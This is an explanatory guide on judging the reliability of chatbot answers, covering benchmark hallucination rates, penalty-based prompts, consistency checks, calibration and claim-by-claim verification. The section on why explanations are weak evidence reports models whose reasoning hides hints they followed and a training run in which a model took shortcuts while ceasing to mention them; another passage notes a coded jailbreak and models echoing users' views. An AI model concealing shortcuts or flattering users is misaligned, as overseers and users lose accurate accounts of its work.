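On plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini overtook it in accuracy only when told in the prompt that nothing but correct answers would count. The last two rows also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When it was free to decline, 43% of the answers it gave were right. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

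Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules, so their explanation is an argument from incentives rather than a measured effect.

### When a bare request fails

In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt ended, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", again adding "if you know". In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

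The prompt may be part of the problem. It specified a date format but no wording for declining to answer, so a date remained the likely continuation. As when supplying documents, it makes sense to include the exact sentence the model should use if it doesn't have the answer.

Models still guess often when the request is clearer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models without search on 6,000 difficult questions. The prompt told them to be clear if they didn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest. Grok 4 was equally accurate but gave a wrong answer to 64% of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 26% of the rest. The study did not include a comparison without the instruction, so the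 results don't show how much the instruction helped.

### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Telling a model that declining is better than being wrong doesn't tell it how much better. A scoring rule does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − L × (1 − p)

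Declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L × (1 − p). Rearranging gives p × (1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p exceeds the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so it should answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so their threshold is zero.

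The user can set L by dividing the cost of an error by the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose the village treasurer needs the library's opening date for a printed notice. A correct date from the model would save 20 euros in archive searching, and a wrong one would cost 60 euros in reprinting, so L is 3. If the date is for an engraved plaque that costs 180 euros to replace, L is 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to stated stakes. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The prompts expressed each penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining. For a penalty of 3, "I don't know" earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. With either scoring method, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely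 to be right. A smaller test that stated the penalties directly gave similar results.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than 90% were.

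Stating the stakes still helped. When Kalai and colleagues scored answers with a penalty of 1, putting the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The treasurer could adapt this prompt, filling in the names:

> In what year did the public library in (village, district, country) open? A correct year scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong year scores −3. Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. Otherwise write "I don't know" and name a record that would settle the question.

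Because the models answered too often at high stakes, stating a higher penalty than the real one may help. The points serve a different purpose from the payments and threats that made no difference in earlier tests. A payment is meant to make the model try harder, while a scoring rule gives it a basis for choosing between two replies.

Sometimes a guess is welcome, for instance when the user can check it in a few seconds. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with a plain prompt and 46% when told to make its best guess. If the model declines to answer, a user who can check a guess may want to ask for one and use it as a lead.

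### Asking twice and comparing the answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested a check that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The model answers the same question twice, independently. It then receives the question and both answers and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". In a chat product, the user can ask the question in two new chats and compare the answers.

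The check works best when the model's guesses vary widely. DeepSeek's three birthdays would have failed it, and two random dates match only about once in 365 tries. But the check also discards correct answers. Suppose a model gives the right date 70% of the time and one particular wrong date 30% of the time. If the user asks twice, both answers are right in 49% of cases, both are wrong in 9%, and they differ in 42%. Of the answers that pass, 84% are right, up from 70%, but the user now gets a correct answer in only 49% of cases.

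The SimpleQA results show a similar trade-off. Each table cell gives the result for a single answer, then the result with the check. The shares of wrong answers and the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published average scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
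| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models but only a third for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may have repeated its mistakes more often or judged its own answers more leniently.

The main weakness of the method is that a model can repeat the same mistake, so matching answers may still be wrong, as with reworded questions. If a model gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, two answers will agree on it 81% of the time. Huang writes that agreement between samples from one model "supplies no independent witness", since several answers may repeat a single memorised error.

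Users can combine the check with stated stakes. These are the average scores on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Plain question | Stakes stated | Asked twice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Asking twice did at least as well as stating the stakes for every model except Grok 4, where the two were almost equal. Combining them worked best for every model, though it added little for GPT-5. Asking twice becomes more valuable as the penalty for errors rises. Based on the figures above, with a penalty of 3 and plain questions, it would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from about −0.13 to +0.34 and GPT-5's from −0.83 to about zero. Grok 4 and Opus 4.5 would still score below zero.

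### What a stated confidence is worth

A user can also ask, "How sure are you, in percent?" The reply is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But the model generates the percentage as text rather than reading it directly from the probabilities that software uses to pick each token. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models' internal probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but chat users normally see only the written percentage.

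A model's stated confidence can be far too high on hard questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. For example, a model that states 85% confidence on every question but gets 10% right has a calibration error of 75%.

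Those results are out of date. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the exam in June 2025, every reported score was below 30%, and leading models have improved a great deal since. A model that gets 70% right can't be overconfident by more than 30 points on average. The old results are still a reason for caution on questions at the edge of a model's ability, where its confidence may not fall as fast as its accuracy.

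A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores the percentage gets only errors.

An overconfident model may still be more confident in its better answers than in its worse ones. The answers GPT-5-mini gave when it was free to decline were right far more often than the guesses it was forced to make, though fewer than half of them were correct. That test measured whether the model declined, not what percentage it stated, but it suggests treating stated percentages as a ranking. If a model gives ten dates with different levels of confidence, the user can check the least confident first without assuming that dates marked "95%" are right 95% of the time.

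Confidence expressed in words is harder to use than a percentage, because "probably" and "fairly sure" don't stand for fixed probabilities. Tone can also mislead. In Lathkar's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to sound slightly more confident on the questions that needed better retrieval. Asking for a percentage gives the user a number to test, though it doesn't improve the model's judgement.

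The treasurer can run such a test with questions the village can already answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 answers given with 90% confidence should be right, and there is only about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will be. If 14 are right, the treasurer should treat "90%" as closer to 70% for questions of that kind.

The evidence on whether thinking helps is mixed, and most of it is about whether models answer or decline, not the percentages they state. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, thinking made GPT-5's answers much more reliable but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and longer thinking led some models to guess where they had previously declined. All four models in the stated-stakes experiment were reasoning models, and they were still overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9. Thinking may improve a model's judgement of its own answers, but long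 deliberation is not a reason to trust its stated confidence.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, continues to run the AA-Omniscience benchmark on new releases. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and models must answer without search. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The benchmark reports accuracy and two other measures:

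net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model got wrong, rather than declined to answer or got partly right. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false. One that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of its answers are false.

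In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined or partially answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

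LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. OpenAI has suggested that a small model can do well on this measure because, for example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

Google's models have changed a great deal in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the rate counts only failures, and easy questions produce few of them, so the new question set probably explains little of the drop. More likely, Google changed how its models behave when they don't know the answer.

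A newer model doesn't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September 2026 that, on the older question set, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. This works out to wrong answers on 23.8% of all questions, up from 22.0%. Both models had a net score of about 43.4 because the newer model's extra errors cancelled out its extra correct answers.

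These rates may not carry over to ordinary chats. The benchmark's original prompt told models that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly, which users rarely write. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. In the 2025 results, the most reliable model also varied by field, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

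The best model also depends on how serious an error would be. Gemini 4 Carbon's place in the ranking implies that it answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. If it got 60% right, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean it answered only 1.6% of all questions wrongly. If each wrong answer loses one point, it would score about 58 points per 100 questions, below Fable 5.2's 67. If each loses three points, it would score about 55, while Fable 5.2 would fall to 43. Fable 5.2 would therefore be better for someone who can easily correct a mistake, and Gemini for the treasurer ordering an engraved plaque.

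## Deciding which fluent answers to check, and how

Even the most accurate models get some questions wrong. It works better to choose which answers to check by the kind of claim and the harm an error would cause than to check everything or only what sounds doubtful. Checking everything uses up much of the time the model saved, and most false answers sound fine.

### Why good prose says little about truth

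A model can put a guessed date into a fluent sentence because its training text contains many sentences of that form but rarely or never includes the date itself.

Among people, good prose is some evidence of knowledge, since someone who writes precisely about a subject has often studied it. Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence is worth:

odds after reading = odds before × (share of true answers that are fluent / share of false answers that are fluent)

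Suppose a statement has a 70% chance of being true, or odds of 7 to 3. If 90% of people who know the answer write fluently about it and only 30% of the others do, fluency triples the odds and raises the chance to 87.5%. If a model writes fluently in 99% of its true answers and 98% of its false ones, fluency raises the chance only to 70.2%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a reader who judges a model's prose like a person's can overestimate the chance that a fluent answer is true.

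A model's tendency to write grammatical sentences can compete with other learned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. When a coded prompt tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to explain how to make a bomb, the model completed a grammatical sentence before it refused. Anthropic attributes the delay to internal patterns that favour grammar and consistency with the text so far. The same tendency might lead a model to supply a date once it has begun a sentence that needs one, though Anthropic did not test that.

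### Longer explanations and readers' trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants couldn't see the model's internal probabilities, and most lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions themselves, so they had to go by the text. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

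In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how confident it sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probabilities, so that explanations sounded less certain when the probability was lower, readers estimated the answers' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

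The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now outdated. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Readers would have less room to overestimate the models' accuracy on easier everyday questions. The effect of length is more likely to last because it depends on readers rather than on a particular model, although people have since had more practice with chatbots.

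In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, warn that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors". One way to notice more of these cues is to break an answer into a list of single claims before deciding what to check. The list leaves out the explanation, which may have raised the reader's confidence without good reason.

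### Ten weeks of the same questions

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and covers 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the repeated answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

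Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all four. In a few cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

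Asking the same 22 questions daily shows how stable the answers are, but those questions can't represent everything people ask. Results were worse in an earlier trial in August, when Full Fact (2026) asked different questions, about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

Yet chatbots did well in a similar-sounding test that month by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse. Repetition may explain part of the difference between the two tests, since an established propaganda story has probably attracted many rebuttals and a new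 fake image only a few.

### Claims that deserve a check

Exact details are the first thing to look for. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a November 2026 study of whether models can detect errors, also analyzes which parts of a text models get wrong. Numbers and dates had the highest error rates, and the names of people and man-made things were also risky. The analysis used a collection of model-written text from 2023, so the ranking is more useful than the rates.

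More recently, *Introducing NewsBench*, from the AI evaluation company Forum AI, reported that about 30% of chatbots' answers about the news contained at least one checkable error, such as a wrong date, number, attribution or policy detail. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The study covered more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI used automated judges calibrated against experts, so the rates depend partly on how well the calibration worked.

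An error rate per answer also depends on how much each answer contains. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 3.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.965¹⁰ = 30%

So most claims in such an answer can be right, and a chatbot that writes longer answers may look worse even if its individual claims are just as reliable. A long answer also needs more checking than a short one because it contains more claims that could be wrong.

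Quotations need checking because a model can produce a plausible sentence in somebody's style as easily as the real one. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that in an early BBC test of now-outdated chatbots, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. References also need checking, since the pages an answer cites often don't support it.

Answers about rules that vary by place are risky because a question may not say which place the user means. When the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT, "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. That is true for travellers who need a visa, but UK residents don't need a visa. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that Perplexity described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where the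 law doesn't regulate it.

Answers about information that changes can be out of date even when the product can search. When Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that had stopped applying in October 2024. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advisory service that no longer exists.

Voting questions combine both problems, since deadlines vary by place and election. In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on practical voting questions for a US non-profit. It found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage, reports that Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three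 and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A last warning sign is an answer that matches what the user hoped for. Models tend to agree with views stated in the prompt, and users feel little need to check an answer they like. If the user would have checked the opposite answer, this one is worth checking too.

### Why an explanation is weak evidence

Once a model has given an answer, that answer is in its context, which makes text that supports it a likely continuation. A justification requested afterward is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than people often assume.

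The justification may also describe a method that the model never used. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, which it hadn't done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum internally. In other cases the explanation is accurate. When the same model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps included computing the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that computation inside the model. A user who sees only the text can't tell whether the model used the method it describes.

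Reasoning written before the answer deserves more trust, because the model can use it to work out the answer, but it can still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are old, but Redwood Research found in 2026 that summaries of GPT-5.6's reasoning also rarely mentioned such hints.

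Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

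In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages don't apply to Gemini as people use it. The results still show that a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

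Written steps are still useful because a user can check them. If a model shows how 8,000 euros grow to 11,930.44 euros in eleven years, the user can check each line of the calculation, however the model found the result. The same goes for code, deductions from stated premises and quotations from a supplied document. A sentence such as "Local records confirm that the library opened in 1961" can't be checked this way and only adds a second claim to verify.

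Checking each step also won't reveal what the steps leave out. For a program, the user can change an input and see whether the result changes correctly. For twelve years, a program that calculates the balance should return 12,371.87 euros, while one that just prints the expected answer will return 11,930.44 again.

### What each check can miss

Every method of checking has blind spots:

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
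|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Invented quotations, unsupported claims, miscopied figures | Mistakes in the source, an outdated page, facts that the answer leaves out |
| Recompute | Mistakes in arithmetic | Wrong inputs or a wrong formula |
| Ask again in a new chat | Guesses that vary | A mistake that the model repeats |
| Ask another model with search | Mistakes particular to the first model, some outdated facts | Mistakes that both models make, small changes of detail |

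Asking another model is the most tempting of these, because it takes a few seconds and gives a verdict on the whole text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* is the best test of how far to trust that verdict. The researchers had language models insert errors into correct passages from Wikipedia and from sets of factual questions. One altered passage said that Samsung's televisions run webOS, which is LG's system. Fourteen models then judged altered and unaltered passages without search. They could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so guessing or always answering "uncertain" would score about 50%.

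These are some of the results in English. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Score | Answered "uncertain" | Correct among definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 56% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 0.3% | 54% |

GPT-5-mini scored lower than GPT-5.4, but its definite verdicts were right more often because it answered "uncertain" for more than half of the passages. A user who asks a model to check something should therefore offer "uncertain" as an answer and follow up when the model gives it. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for 92% of English passages about invented subjects and identified the rest as false, so a user who treated "uncertain" as approval would have accepted nearly all of them.

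Finding the error was harder than noticing there was one. On a 0-to-100 scale that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 for locating the altered words and GPT-5.4 scored 43. Even when GPT-5.4 found the right words, it gave the right correction only 64% of the time, so a model's correction should be looked up before it goes into a text.

Inserted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, although the researchers report that models good at handling one kind also tended to be good at handling the other. They tested search only on five Qwen3 models. Search improved detection, location and correction, generally more than thinking did, but the stronger models gained little. It is therefore unclear how much search would help a leading model.

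The quality of the evidence also matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by professional fact-checkers. The models struggled to predict the ratings, partly because they had to choose among six grades of truth, but they did better when given selected evidence. This is another reason to paste the relevant passage into the prompt instead of relying on the second model to find it.

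Two models that search the web may also retrieve the same pages. In the BBC news test, nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services in the test publish in other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall. If the English page has a different figure from the local one, a second chatbot may well confirm the first one's mistake.

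Suppose you combine two checks that each miss 30% of errors. Only 9% of errors get past both if the checks fail independently, but 30% do if they miss the same ones. Opening a source and redoing a sum fail for different reasons, so they make a better pair than two chatbots.

### Six claims in one notice

Suppose the village treasurer asks a model to write a notice for the library's anniversary and attaches the cleaning contract. The prompt mentions that the new opening hours seem to be a success. The model writes:

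> Our library opened on 12 September 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up. As Cicero wrote, "If you have a garden and a library, you have everything you need." Visits have risen since the new opening hours began. Cleaning the library will cost 7,680 euros in 2026. Donors can deduct gifts of up to 20% of their income from tax.

The treasurer can rank the claims by multiplying the chance of an error by its cost. A check is worthwhile if

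chance of error × cost of error × share of errors the check finds > cost of the check

The estimates below are rough, but they are good enough to put the claims in order:

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction | 40% | 500 euros | 200 euros | The national tax authority's current page |
| Opening date | 90% | 60 euros | 54 euros | The village archive |
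| Rise in visits | 40% | 100 euros | 40 euros | The library's monthly counts |
| Cleaning cost | 20% | 100 euros | 20 euros | The contract, then a calculator |
| Cicero quotation | 50% | 10 euros | 5 euros | The original letter, or delete it |
| Year of the Berlin Wall | 0.1% | 60 euros | 0.06 euros | None |

The tax rule is the first thing to check because donors may act on it. It varies by country and can change each year, and the prompt didn't name the country. A second chatbot could give another country's limit, so the treasurer should check with the tax authority instead.

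The opening date is the claim most likely to be wrong. Asking again in a new chat would probably produce a different date, which would show that the first was a guess, but it wouldn't supply the right one. An archive search is worthwhile because it costs 20 euros and the expected loss is 54.

The model had no visitor numbers, only the treasurer's remark that the new hours seemed to be a success. The library should compare its counts with the same months of the previous year, since visits may rise every autumn anyway.

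The figure of 7,680 euros for cleaning in 2026 is wrong because it assumes twelve monthly payments of 640 euros. The contract starts on 1 March, so the village will pay for only ten months that year, or 6,400 euros. Checking only the multiplication, which is correct, would not have revealed the error.

The quotation is a popular, altered English version of a line from Cicero's letter to the scholar Varro, which mentions a garden in a library. This version is so widespread that a new chat or a second model would probably confirm it. Only the letter would show whether the wording is accurate, and if nobody has time to look it up, the notice can omit the quotation.
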